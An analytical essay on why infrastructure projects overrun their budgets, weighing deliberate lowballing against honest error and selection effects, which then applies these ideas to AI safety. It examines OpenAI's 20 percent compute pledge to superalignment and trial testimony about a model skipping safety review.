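An argument by elimination fails if a possible explanation is left out or rejected too early. Flyvbjerg and his colleagues acknowledged that they had not provided final proof and called for interviews with many forecasters.

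The claim about incentives is probably the safest. Promoters of a rail line often have to win a vote or a competitive grant, whereas most US highway money goes to the states by formula. If promoters understate costs to win, rail projects should overrun more than road projects, and they do. But rail costs may also be harder to estimate than road costs, and the researchers offered the comparison only as speculation.

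Cost estimates probably did not improve much, but the evidence doesn't rule out a modest improvement. With a standard deviation of 39 percentage points, the average overruns of the earlier and later halves of 111 projects would typically differ by about 7 points by chance alone, so a real improvement of 10 points could easily go unnoticed. In a second test, which used the year of completion for 246 projects, the typical difference due to chance falls to about 5 points.

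Even if estimates did not improve at all, the forecasters may have been sincere, since the student studies suggested that sincere optimism can survive repeated delays. Flyvbjerg (2017), in *Introduction*, a chapter on very large projects, gives two reasons why planners might not learn. Many of these projects have leaders who lack deep experience in the field, and the leadership changes repeatedly before the work is done. Planners also tend to see their own project as unique, which stops them from learning from other projects.

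Flyvbjerg had already softened his position by then. The 2002 article rejected optimism as a primary cause, but in *Truth and Lies About Megaprojects* (2007) he said that optimism and deliberate misrepresentation both fit the data. He now expected misrepresentation to matter more, and optimism less, where political pressure was higher. That is plausible, but it means that overrun figures alone cannot show who deliberately misrepresented costs.

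### Which estimate, and which project?

In 2018 Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui, who study construction at two Australian universities, published an unusually hostile critique that likened the 2002 findings to "fake news". *Academics clash on causes of transport cost overruns* (Forster, 2018) quotes the critique at length. *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* (Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues, 2018) replied to it in a similarly hostile tone.

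Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui objected that the decision to build is an ambiguous starting point, because no international standard determines how detailed an estimate must be by then. They preferred to start from the budget when the construction contract is signed. Flyvbjerg and colleagues answered that the right baseline depends on the question. The contract budget is suitable for judging a builder, but a board or parliament that approved the project before the contract was signed cannot have relied on that budget. This answer is clearly right for detecting lowballing.

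The size of an overrun depends on which date counts as the decision to build, and that date can be hard to identify. Eliasson (2024), in *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects*, examined 276 Swedish transport projects that finished between 2004 and 2022. Their costs exceeded the estimates at the government's final go-ahead by 4 percent on average, with a median of 1 percent. But in a partly overlapping set of projects, estimates had already risen by almost 60 percent on average between a project's first appearance in the national plan and the point when it was ready to start. On these averages, a project that entered the plan with an estimated cost of 100 would reach the go-ahead at nearly 160 and finish at about 166, an overrun of 4 percent measured from the go-ahead or 66 percent measured from its entry into the plan.

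The larger number may be more relevant, because Sweden rarely cancels a project once it is in the plan, which Eliasson calls "lock-in". The government therefore commits to projects in practice on the basis of poor estimates, years before it formally approves them with good ones. Flyvbjerg and his co-authors accept that this happens and that their own baseline therefore understates the problem. Eliasson works for the Swedish Transport Administration as well as a university, so he has some stake in how its estimates look, though his account of its planning is unflattering.

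The critics also blamed changes of scope, since the finished project is often not the one that the planners costed. The 2002 article discusses a case in which the extra scope was partly safety. Los Angeles added better street crossings, fences and pavements to its Blue Line light railway, at substantial cost. It can seem unfair to compare the cost of the safer railway with the budget for the less safe one. Flyvbjerg and his co-authors responded that promoters may leave safety out at first because a cheaper plan is more likely to go ahead, although they will have to pay for it later.

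Their 2018 reply adds that planners know scope tends to grow, so they could budget for it even if they cannot foresee the particular change. On this view, scope growth causes overruns, but the "root cause" is the failure to expect it. This is a fair criticism of the estimates, but it does not show that the planners were dishonest. An engineer may leave out likely additions because the client asked only for the price of the current design.

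Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui's third complaint was that "error or lie", the question in the 2002 article's subtitle, is a false choice. Flyvbjerg and his co-authors denied saying that error and lying could not occur together, and quoted a 2009 article that called delusion and deception "complementary rather than alternative explanations". The denial is accurate, but the 2002 article did say that error could not explain the underestimates, so the critics had reason to read it as a choice.

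The critics accepted that overruns are common but disputed the 2002 article's summary that nine in ten projects go over budget. This objection was weaker. They cited an analysis of 836 Australian projects by the Grattan Institute, a think tank, in which only 34 percent went over budget. According to the 2018 reply, the institute had assumed no early overrun wherever early figures were missing, as they were for 68 percent of projects. It had also removed 56 of the 542 projects in its larger dataset as outliers. Of the 51 projects for which its researchers collected the data by hand, 65 percent went over budget, and the average overrun across all 51 was 52 percent. Love himself had earlier found overruns in 55 of 58 Australian projects, even though he measured from the contract.

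Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2019) argued in *On de-bunking 'fake news' in a post truth era* that the evidence that the planning fallacy explains overruns also rests on flawed methods.

### How honest estimates produce overruns

An earlier and more damaging objection came from Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), who showed in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls* that approved projects can overrun on average even if nobody lied or was optimistic.

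Suppose five firms each estimate the cost of the same job, which will really cost 100. Their estimates are honest and correct on average, with a standard deviation of 20, so about two-thirds of such estimates fall between 80 and 120. The approver picks the lowest. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the lowest of five lies on average 1.16 standard deviations below the true cost:

100 − 1.16 × 20 ≈ 77.

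The job then costs 100, which is 30 percent more than 77.

Overruns are also very frequent in this example, affecting about 97 percent of winners, because the winning estimate is too high only if all five are, which has a probability of 1 in 32. With three firms, 88 percent of winners overrun, and the lowest estimate averages 83, which implies an overrun of about 20 percent. These figures happen to be close to those in the 2002 sample, both for the share of all projects that overran (86 percent) and for the average overrun on roads. The match shows that even mild competition between honest estimators can produce overruns this frequent and this large, though it isn't evidence of how those projects were actually chosen.

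The overrun grows with the number of competitors and the uncertainty of their estimates. With ten firms, it would be about 44 percent. With five firms and a standard deviation of 10 instead of 20, it would be only 13 percent.

Governments usually choose between different projects. To estimate the cost overruns that this selection alone could cause, Eliasson and Fosgerau took 461 road and rail proposals that competed for a place in Sweden's investment plan for 2010–2021. They treated the recorded costs and benefits as true, added random errors that averaged zero, and selected the 100 projects that then appeared to offer the most benefit for their cost. The average overrun was about 15 percent when the errors had a standard deviation of 30 percent, and about 30 percent when the standard deviation was 50 percent.

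They also proved that a stricter threshold for approval makes the overruns larger. An approver who reacts to past overruns by accepting only the most attractive proposals will be more disappointed than before, although the approved projects will be better on average than projects chosen at random.

This refutes the claim that honest estimates must be too high as often as they are too low, since that holds for all proposals but not for the approved ones. It also offers a reason why overruns might persist for 70 years, because experience removes the selection effect only if it makes estimates more precise or teaches approvers to correct for it. Eliasson and Fosgerau added that they had refuted Flyvbjerg's argument but not his conclusion, and that there is substantial evidence of deliberate deception. Flyvbjerg and his co-authors nevertheless repeated in 2018 that honest errors would be random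 or close to random.

In principle, an approver could distinguish selection from lying by having an independent estimator cost every proposal before choosing one. If selection is the only problem, the original estimates will be right on average across all the proposals. If promoters are lying or optimistic, the estimates for the rejected proposals will be too low as well. Independent estimates are needed because rejected projects are never built and so have no final costs to compare.

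Selecting the lowest estimate is innocent only when the approver does it. Suppose a manager at an AI developer asks five engineers how long a set of safety tests will take, and gives the board only the shortest answer as the expected duration. Every engineer was honest, but the manager withheld four higher estimates. That is close to lowballing, and it is lowballing if the manager believed the higher estimates.

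Skewed costs can produce overruns too. A project might have a 70 percent chance of costing 100, a 20 percent chance of costing 150 and a 10 percent chance of costing 300. The most likely cost is 100 but the average is 130, so an estimator who reports 100 will usually be right, yet the average overrun will be 30 percent. Eliasson's Swedish data partly fit this pattern. Costs rose by 20 percent or less during planning for half of the projects, and a minority with enormous increases pulled up the average. Skewness alone does not explain the 2002 data, though, because if it were the only cause, most projects would have finished on budget.

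When Eurotunnel, the owner of the Channel Tunnel, offered shares to the public in 1987, its prospectus called 10 percent a reasonable allowance for unforeseen construction costs. The actual cost was twice the forecast. The 2002 article calls this deception because investors received a best-case figure and took it for an average one. The overrun does not show whether the directors knew the difference.

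### What planners have admitted

The best evidence of intent comes from people who made the forecasts. In the 1980s Martin Wachs, an American scholar of transport planning, interviewed officials, consultants and planners who had worked on US public transport projects. Many said they had to "cook" their forecasts to produce numbers that would satisfy their superiors. One planner had repeatedly lowered the cost estimates and raised the passenger forecasts for a local politician who wanted a federal grant. When the project turned out badly, the politician told the press that the staff seemed to have made a big mistake.

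Flyvbjerg and the consultancy COWI later interviewed people in similar positions who had worked on large transport projects in the UK. "You know that the budget is too low", said one local planner, who found it hard to pass this message on because high costs reduced the chance of national funding. Another interviewee said of project approval, "It's all about passing the test". Unlike cost statistics, the planner's account shows both that the planner knew the budget was too low and that there was something to gain from the lower figure.

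But these interviews cannot show how common the practice is. Flyvbjerg and his co-authors described their 258 projects as 20 to 30 times as many as Wachs had studied, which implies that he covered roughly ten. Wachs acknowledged that most of his evidence was circumstantial, and his claim that the abuse was "nearly universal" was a hypothesis. People who agree to discuss misleading forecasts may also have seen more of them than their colleagues. And a forecaster whose numbers proved badly wrong might rather blame political pressure than incompetence, although admitting to deception would also damage the forecaster's reputation.

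The two sets of interviews are good evidence that some planners deliberately understate costs, but they don't show how much of the average overrun of 28 percent comes from deliberate understatement. Flyvbjerg therefore went too far in 2007 when he claimed that they disproved honest error and optimism as explanations wherever political pressure is high.

Some of the forecasters Wachs interviewed said they kept estimates low for another reason: to save public money, since contractors would spend whatever the budget allowed. Such an estimate is false, but it is lowballing only if the forecaster also meant it to win approval. It can still do harm, because the approver may choose the project over a better one whose cost was estimated honestly.

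Some promoters may also understate costs without deciding to deceive anyone. In Access Magazine's *No Lying Game*, a former editor of the magazine suggested that most promoters are convinced their project is right and subconsciously arrive at the figures that justify it. They would be insulted to hear this called lying, and if an interviewer asked whether they had understated the cost, they would sincerely say no.

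### Reference class forecasting

An approver can correct for low estimates without knowing what causes them. Reference class forecasting, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed in 1979, predicts a project's cost from what happened to similar projects instead of from a detailed plan. Suppose a city's engineers expect a tram line to cost $100 million. The city would proceed as follows:

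1. It collects records of comparable tram lines, known as the reference class. Suppose there are ten.
2. It works out how far each one overran, measured from the stage that the new project has reached. Suppose the overruns were −5, 0, 5, 10, 15, 25, 35, 50, 80 and 150 percent.
3. It decides how much risk of exceeding the budget it will accept. At even odds, it uses the median overrun, 20 percent. If it wants to be 80 percent sure, it uses 50 percent, because eight of the ten lines overran by that much or less.
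4. It adds this "uplift" to the engineers' estimate, for a budget of $120 million or $150 million.

A government that funds many lines at once might prefer the mean, 36.5 percent, because savings on some projects help pay for overruns on others. The mean is well above the median because one line cost two and a half times its estimate.

Planners of the Edinburgh tram at first used a cost forecast that the project had an 80 percent chance of staying within, but the tram cost more. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui counted this as a failure of the forecasting method. Flyvbjerg and his co-authors replied that one project in five should exceed such a forecast, and that the planners had later gone back to conventional estimating. Both points are reasonable, but they mean a single project can rarely prove the method wrong. A fair test needs many forecasts, about a fifth of which should turn out too low if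 the method works.

Supporters of reference class forecasting point to about a dozen evaluations in which it did better than other methods. One, by Batselier and Vanhoucke, used records of real construction projects and found it the most accurate method for both cost and time. Flyvbjerg makes such forecasts for clients, so he is not a neutral judge, but others have reported good results too. Eliasson cites a 2021 study which found that overruns fell after the UK adopted the method. He also cites Norwegian studies in which overruns fell sharply after the government brought in outside experts to check early estimates, so reference classes are not the only remedy that seems to work.

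The method corrects the size of a budget better than it corrects the choice of project. If an approver adds a 30 percent uplift to every proposal, the cheapest one is still the cheapest, and a promoter who lied still beats an honest rival. Promoters who know the uplift in advance can also subtract it from their estimates. An approver can make that harder by keeping a record for each promoter and applying a larger uplift to those whose estimates have been furthest off.

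### Applying this to AI safety work

The construction studies make it more likely that AI developers understate safety costs, whether deliberately or not. Many kinds of large projects overrun their budgets. In 2002, Flyvbjerg and his co-authors judged from data on several hundred other projects that IT systems, power plants and weapons were at least as prone to overruns as transport projects. AI developers compete for capital much as cities compete for rail grants. But the studies give no usable estimate of how much developers understate safety costs, or how much of the understatement is deliberate.

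An AI data centre is a construction project, so it may well run over budget, as large projects often do. An overrun would affect the price of a chip-hour but not the number of chip-hours that safety testing needs, so a developer could forecast that number well even if it forecast the price badly.

A reference class for safety testing would be very small. If a developer has tested five comparable models, the worst overrun among them falls, on average, at about the 83rd percentile of possible overruns. A board that wanted 80 percent certainty of staying within budget would in effect be budgeting for a repeat of that overrun, so one unusual model could double its budget. Developers could pool their records to enlarge the class, but they would first have to agree on what counts as a safety test. They would also have to treat new models as comparable to earlier ones, which may be less justified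 in AI than in tunnelling because a model with new abilities can require tests that did not exist a year earlier.

Safety work also has no agreed endpoint, so a developer that cuts its tests short may have no overrun, even if its estimate was far too low. The cost of safer crossings in Los Angeles eventually appeared in the accounts because the city built them, but if an AI developer leaves tests out of its plan and never runs them, their cost will not appear in its accounts.

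Comparing the resources used per completed test with the plan would avoid part of this problem. Suppose a developer budgets 100,000 chip-hours for 40 tests, uses all of them and completes only 25 tests. The total shows no overrun, but each test took 4,000 chip-hours on average instead of 2,500, an overrun of 60 percent. The comparison works only if the tests are of similar size and the developer does not quietly make them easier.

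The most basic obstacle is that developers do not publish the estimates of safety costs they gave their boards at the time of the decision. Without those estimates, nobody could calculate an overrun, even with complete figures on what developers spent on safety. Flyvbjerg and his co-authors could do their research because governments keep budgets for decades and auditors check them. Researchers would also need to know when the decision was really made. A board may formally approve a release after seeing the test results, but if the company has already announced the date and promised the model to customers, the estimate that mattered is the one the board saw before those commitments.

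## OpenAI's pledge of 20 percent of its compute

In July 2023 OpenAI publicly pledged 20 percent of its compute to one kind of safety work. Several people close to the project later said that its team received a small fraction of that amount. The pledge was a promise to spend, not an estimate of cost, so whether OpenAI broke it is a separate question from whether the episode shows anything about what its leaders thought safety work would cost.

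### The announcement

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team to work on aligning superintelligence, meaning AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher roughly as capable as a human one, then use vast amounts of compute to have it work out how to align more powerful systems. It aimed to solve the core technical problems in four years.

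Near the top of the announcement, OpenAI says it is starting a new team and "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it repeats the figure, says the compute will go towards solving superintelligence alignment "over the next four years", and adds that many teams should contribute.

Leike explained the 20 percent figure later that month in a podcast interview, *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023). He said "secured" meant all the compute OpenAI could already use plus all it had ordered. In his account, the share had to be large enough to show that OpenAI was serious, but a much larger one would have made people doubt that the company could spare it and still train leading models. Leike said "we don't really know" how much compute the work needed, and that it might be much less than 20 percent or a lot more.

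In August Leike told Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that the compute was for solving the problem, "not necessarily for this particular team". For example, the Superalignment team might develop a method and another team might use most of the compute to scale it up.

### Refused requests and resignations

The team had about 20 members when it started. Four months later, OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, with Sutskever voting in favour. The staff rebelled, Altman returned, and Sutskever left the board. Sutskever never came back to work, according to *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), a Fortune article based on about half a dozen unnamed sources.

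Kahn's sources said that the team's regular compute budget was far below what it expected, and that managers routinely rejected its requests for extra "flex" capacity between quarterly budget reviews. They said Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. The team published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but one source said that the lack of compute held back its more ambitious ideas.

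OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure on Tuesday, May 14, 2024, and Leike announced his own the next day, ABC17 News reported. On Friday Leike publicly criticised the company. OpenAI told the remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs. The team had existed for just over ten months of its planned four years.

### How strong is the evidence?

Leike gave his account under his own name, in posts reproduced on a forum page titled *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI*. He wrote that the team had been "sailing against the wind" for the past few months and was sometimes "struggling for compute". He had run the team, so he was in a position to know. But the posts include no figure, and a team can struggle for compute while receiving everything its employer promised. Leike also wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about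 priorities for quite some time, so he was not a neutral witness.

Kahn's sources were more specific, and all of them said the team never received close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. They stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their equity. But they named the executives involved and described a procedure that OpenAI could have disputed, and the company did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. The main weakness of their account is that members of a team know their own budget better than they know what other teams spend on the same problem.

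The only published estimate of the team's actual share comes from Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's April 2026 New Yorker profile of Altman, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI #16*. Four people who had worked on the team or closely with it estimated that it had 1 to 2 percent of the company's compute. A researcher on the team added that most of this was on "the oldest cluster with the worst chips". The researchers believed that OpenAI was saving its better hardware for profitable work, which the company disputes. Tech Brew's summary of the article repeats the figures but does not independently confirm them.

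The age of the chips could greatly affect the team's share of the computing. If the estimate counts chips, and the team's chips were a third as fast as everyone else's, 2 percent of the chips would provide only about 0.7 percent of the computing.

The three accounts agree, though some of the New Yorker's four sources may also have spoken to Fortune. Together, the accounts make it very likely that the team received far less than a fifth of OpenAI's compute. The range of 1 to 2 percent is less certain because it comes from four people's statements rather than a published budget.

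### Twenty percent of what?

Giving the team a small share of compute does not necessarily break the pledge, because the wording allows several readings. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team how to calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant 20 percent each year for four years, 5 percent each year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and the bulk in the fourth.

An invented example shows how much these readings differ. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute in 2023, where a unit is a batch of chips running for one year, and that its compute then tripled every year. A fifth of the 2023 amount is 20 units. The table shows what each reading would require, with the share of that year's compute in brackets.

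| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 (100 units) | Year 2 (300) | Year 3 (900) | Year 4 (2,700) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of all compute, including new chips | 20 (20%) | 60 (20%) | 180 (20%) | 540 (20%) | 800 |
| 20 units every year | 20 (20%) | 20 (6.7%) | 20 (2.2%) | 20 (0.7%) | 80 |
| 20 units spread evenly | 5 (5%) | 5 (1.7%) | 5 (0.6%) | 5 (0.2%) | 20 |
| 20 units, mostly in the last year | 1 (1%) | 1 (0.3%) | 1 (0.1%) | 17 (0.6%) | 20 |

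The most generous reading requires 40 times as much compute as the least generous ones. Much of the public understood the pledge this way. The South China Morning Post omitted the words "to date" when it wrote that OpenAI was dedicating 20 percent of the compute "it has secured over the next four years". Wiblin introduced his interview by saying that OpenAI would give the project over 20 percent of its computational resources, although one of his listeners had asked whether the share would shrink as the company grew. The words "to date" rule this reading out, so OpenAI did not break its promise merely by failing to give the project a fifth of the chips it bought later.

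The team existed only during the first year. If it received 1 to 2 percent of 100 units, OpenAI would have missed its pledge by a wide margin under the second reading and by a smaller one under the third, but met it under the fourth.

The third reading is closer to the reported figures than it looks, because the company was growing. If compute tripled smoothly, OpenAI would have had about 250 units by May 2024, and 2 percent of that is 5 units a year, the required rate. So the top of the range given by the New Yorker's sources would fit an even spread if they were describing the team's last months.

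Undelivered chips complicate the comparison further. OpenAI counted chips on order as part of the compute it had secured, so in the example perhaps only 50 of the 100 units were running at first. One to two percent of 50 is only 0.5 to 1 unit, but the company could not hand out chips that had not arrived. The team may not have been ready for a fifth of the chips anyway. Leike told Filan that the team still had a lot of work to do on how to use the compute wisely.

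The refusals of the team's requests for compute suggest that the limit came from management, though management may itself have been short of chips. If the team had simply been slow to find uses for its compute, managers would have had few requests to refuse. The fourth reading is still possible, because a slow start would have been reasonable.

The four years end in July 2027, so on the last reading OpenAI still has time to fulfill the pledge. In the example, fulfilling all of it in the fourth year would take only 0.7 percent of the compute available that year.

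### OpenAI's defence

On July 22, 2024, five U.S. senators asked Altman whether OpenAI would honour its commitment to dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources to safety research. If so, they asked how, and if not, what the real percentage was. According to NDTV (2024), Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, replied that OpenAI continued to uphold the promise. His letter added that OpenAI had always intended the compute for safety efforts across the company, not for one team, and Altman posted much the same the next day. The senators had asked for a percentage only if the answer was no, so Kwon's reply did not have to include one.

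OpenAI has a good case that the compute was not for one team. The announcement said that many teams would contribute, and Leike, who wrote it with Sutskever, told Wiblin the same thing long before any public dispute. This undermines the common claim that OpenAI promised a fifth of its compute to the Superalignment team. But the announcement's opening paragraph mentions the new team and the compute in the same sentence, and many readers understandably connected them.

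If other teams' compute counted toward the pledge, those teams would have had to use most of the pledged compute. With the Superalignment team using 1 or 2 units in the first year of the example, the rest of the company would have needed to use another 3 or 4 units on aligning superintelligence to stay on an even schedule, or 18 or 19 to reach 20 units every year. Another 3 or 4 units is possible, but 18 or 19 would mean that OpenAI gave the Superalignment team, which it called its "chief basic research bet", no more than a tenth of the compute it used on aligning superintelligence.

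The other part of the defence is weaker. In 2023 OpenAI promised compute for aligning superintelligence, but the 2024 letter refers to AI safety in general. The announcement described the new team's work as an addition to existing work on the safety of models such as ChatGPT. Leike told Filan in an interview that probably more than a hundred people were already working on aligning OpenAI's current models. If their compute counts, OpenAI could have met much of the pledge without doing anything new. The broad definition might even cover routine monitoring of its AI systems, which by 2026 added about 20 percent to compute use, according to *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026).

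OpenAI may therefore be telling the truth about its total spending on safety and still have spent much less than the promised fifth of its compute on the problem it named in 2023. A breakdown of its compute by purpose, with the 2023 total as the baseline, would settle this.

### Was the pledge a form of lowballing?

Lowballing requires someone to approve the understated cost, and it is not obvious who that would be for the pledge. The best candidates are the researchers who were deciding whether to join OpenAI or stay there. The announcement invited researchers to apply, and Leike later told the New Yorker that the pledge had been "a pretty effective retention tool".

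For these researchers, the pledge at least partly meets three of the four tests. OpenAI gave the figure before they decided, and Leike's remark suggests that some of them relied on it. The company also gained by keeping skilled people and looking responsible, which it could do before spending anything.

There is also some evidence that OpenAI's leaders knew the pledge was unrealistic. According to the New Yorker, Leike complained to Murati about the missing compute, and she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. If OpenAI's leaders already thought so when they made the pledge in July 2023, they did not expect to keep it.

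But that would be overpromising, not lowballing, because these researchers wanted a large safety budget.

No public document shows how much compute anyone thought the team would need when OpenAI made the pledge. The pledge doesn't show this either, because by Leike's account OpenAI chose 20 percent as large enough to be convincing and small enough to spare. The figures therefore don't establish that the work needed 20 percent or that 1 or 2 percent was a deliberate underestimate.

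The team's rejected requests for chips would be better evidence. The requests presumably stated how much compute an experiment needed, and the executives who rejected them had seen those figures. If one of these executives then told the board or an investor that alignment research had all the compute it needed, that could be lowballing, provided the executive believed the figures and was trying to win approval for something. Nobody has publicly reported such an assurance.

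### Was four years too low an estimate?

The four-year goal looks more like lowballing than the compute pledge does, because it may have understated how long safety work takes. A company that expects to build superintelligence within the decade has an incentive to tell people it can solve alignment first.

The deadline was more a target than a forecast, however. Leike told Filan that the team wanted a goal that was ambitious, felt achievable, and would still be useful if AI advanced very quickly. He described it to Wiblin as a "middle ground", because nobody knew how much time there would be. The deadline thus depended partly on when superintelligence might arrive, which does not affect how long alignment takes. OpenAI called the goal "incredibly ambitious" in its announcement and said that success was not guaranteed.

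Leike's schedule was for the team to know by mid-2025 which techniques could align an automated researcher, so that most of the remaining work would be engineering. By mid-2026, the automated researcher would be mostly finished, provided that AI models were capable enough by then. If the team missed the final deadline for other reasons, Leike said, "we have to tell the public".

With about seven months left, OpenAI's leaders do not talk as though they have nearly solved the problem:

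- In September 2026 its new chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that developers may need to slow down as monitoring becomes less reliable, according to Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research*.
- In November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for AI developers to agree on limits to how smart superintelligence gets, with safeguards before each step up, as reported by Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.
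- In a policy statement, OpenAI wrote that it should not pursue fully autonomous self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, until this can be done safely.

The same policy statement says that AI is already speeding up parts of the research used to develop and align new systems. Leike's plan relied on this, so progress could still come quickly. It also means that OpenAI couldn't convincingly blame weak AI models if it misses the deadline.

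Even so, a missed deadline would not show that four years was a low estimate, because nobody can tell how long the work would have taken with the resources the plan assumed. OpenAI disbanded the team in the first year, and accounts of the team's compute suggest that it never had those resources.

There is also no sign that Leike privately expected the work to take longer. He told Wiblin that the approach was "pretty likely" to work, and he invited public criticism of the plan. He may have been too optimistic, as people often are about their own projects. Arguing that the time was deliberately underestimated would require something like an internal schedule from 2023 that ran to eight or ten years.

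### Deceit or a change of priorities

OpenAI may have meant to keep its July promise until the November 2023 board crisis, when Sutskever, the team's most powerful supporter, fell out with the chief executive. That would explain the missing compute without OpenAI having lied in July. According to Kahn's sources, Sutskever was the only member of the team with enough influence to win arguments over compute.

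Five of the sources said that access to compute got worse after the crisis. Another disagreed, saying the problems had been there from the start. The two accounts are close, but the difference matters for judging OpenAI's honesty. If chips were plentiful until November and scarce afterwards, the likely cause is a change of priorities. If the team was short of chips from its first months, the promise may have been empty when OpenAI made it, or the company may have been waiting for deliveries.

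Leike's complaint in May 2024 about "the past few months" fits a change after November slightly better. Murati's reported remark that the commitment was never realistic points slightly the other way, but she may have doubted it at the time or only in hindsight. Her remark also isn't evidence of what Altman believed.

The people who wrote the pledge may have been sincere even if others at the company were not. Leike told Filan that a much larger share would have raised doubts about whether OpenAI could realistically provide it, which suggests that he thought 20 percent was feasible, though he did not control the chips. On the forum page about the resignations, one commenter called the whole project "safety-washing", while another described two competing factions, one that wanted the research and one that tolerated it or valued the publicity. The first commenter answered that if the second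 faction held the real power, its motives were in effect the company's. That is a reasonable judgement of OpenAI, but showing deceit still requires evidence that particular people approved the pledge without intending to fulfil it.

OpenAI's quarterly compute budgets from the second half of 2023 would be the most useful evidence. If OpenAI reserved a growing amount for aligning superintelligence in the first budgets and cut it in those after November, the company changed its mind. If it never reserved close to 5 percent, and nobody had drawn up a schedule for the remaining years, the people who approved the pledge probably had no plan for keeping it. That would be reckless, and also dishonest if they had told one another that the figure was unrealistic.

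The budgets of other research teams would also help explain why OpenAI turned down Superalignment's requests for computing capacity. A surge in demand for ChatGPT could have left every research team short of chips, in which case the refusals would be weak evidence of OpenAI's attitude to safety. If other teams kept getting extra capacity while Superalignment was turned down, scarcity would be a poor explanation.

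## Testimony and reports about safety reviews and testing time

A manager can also understate how much time safety work takes by telling colleagues that a review isn't necessary, which makes the time needed appear to be zero. In spring 2026 a court heard sworn testimony that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had wrongly told a senior colleague that a model could skip its safety review.

Someone who says a model doesn't need a review may be right, or may have misread the rules. The claim is a deliberate understatement only if the speaker believes the review is necessary and says otherwise to get a release approved.

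### Murati's testimony

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, sued the company, Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, for allegedly betraying its nonprofit mission. At the trial in Oakland, California, the jury watched a video deposition by Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer until 2024. She said Altman had told her that the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the deployment safety board that OpenAI shared with Microsoft. A lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman was telling the truth, and she answered "No," according to *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026), a report for The Verge.

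Murati checked the claim with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel. She testified that Kwon's account did not match Altman's, so she had the board review the model as a precaution.

Murati heard both men herself, so she can attest first-hand that their statements differed. She had to infer that Altman's was the false one, though Kwon was well placed to know what the lawyers had decided. Nothing in her reported testimony establishes that Altman knew his statement was false. He may have spoken to a different lawyer, or a lawyer may have told him that no law or contract required a review, and he took that to mean nobody needed to do one.

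The claim clearly passes the timing test, because Altman made it before Murati decided whether to send the model for review. That decision was hers to make, even though she worked for him. The claim probably passes the gain test as well, since skipping a review could bring a release forward. It fails the reliance test, because she checked it and didn't act on it. The claim therefore did no damage in this case, though it could still have been lowballing.

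It remains unclear whether Altman knew that what he said was false. A single question to Kwon exposed the discrepancy, and people tend to avoid lies that are so easy to catch. In Tergiman and Villeval's experiment, managers who kept the same investor almost never told a lie that was certain to be discovered. This makes an honest mistake somewhat more likely. However, a chief executive may expect subordinates to take his word about what the lawyers said. Murati also described a habit of "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). If she was right about the habit, an honest mistake is less likely.

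A message from the legal department would help to settle the matter, and so would the safety board's rules from the time. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan sought similar information in an August 2024 letter to Altman, asking what circumstances, if any, would let a product bypass safety review and who could overrule the reviewers (Warren and Trahan, 2024). If the rules had an exemption that might have covered this model, Altman could easily have believed what he told Murati, but without one his claim would be harder to explain as a mistake.

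### GPT-4 in India and GPT-4 Turbo

Tasha McCauley, a former OpenAI director, gave a similar account in her own deposition. She named the model as GPT-4 Turbo and said that Altman had wrongly claimed legal clearance to skip the safety board before its launch in India, according to Business Insider's *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*. That seems to merge two events. Microsoft tested the unreleased GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India in 2022, and OpenAI did not release GPT-4 Turbo until November 2023.

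Warren and Trahan, citing reporting in The New York Times, recount that the Indian test went ahead before the safety board had approved the model. Microsoft first denied this, then reversed itself after a former OpenAI employee spoke out. The denial may have been false, but it came after the test, so it could not have helped win approval for it. Nobody has reported that anyone told the board beforehand that its review was unnecessary. On the public evidence, this was a skipped safety step, not an understated cost. But it shows that a review shared by two companies can fail if one of them goes ahead without it.

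According to Piedmont Exedra, a Californian news site, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, went further than Murati and contended that Altman released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. If Murati was describing the same model, her testimony contradicts the claim that there was no review, because she said the model did go through the board.

Molo put his version of events to David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side was paying $1,500 an hour as an expert on nonprofit governance. Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Molo had asked him to assume the facts, so his testimony is not evidence that they were true. But he was right that a harmless outcome is no excuse, because whether a claim about a safety step was honest depends on what the speaker believed when making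 it.

### What the directors knew

McCauley and Helen Toner were among the directors who fired Altman in November 2023. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Toner, in her testimony, attributed the firing to a "pattern of behavior" related to "his honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight", rather than to a single cause. McCauley said the directors "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us".

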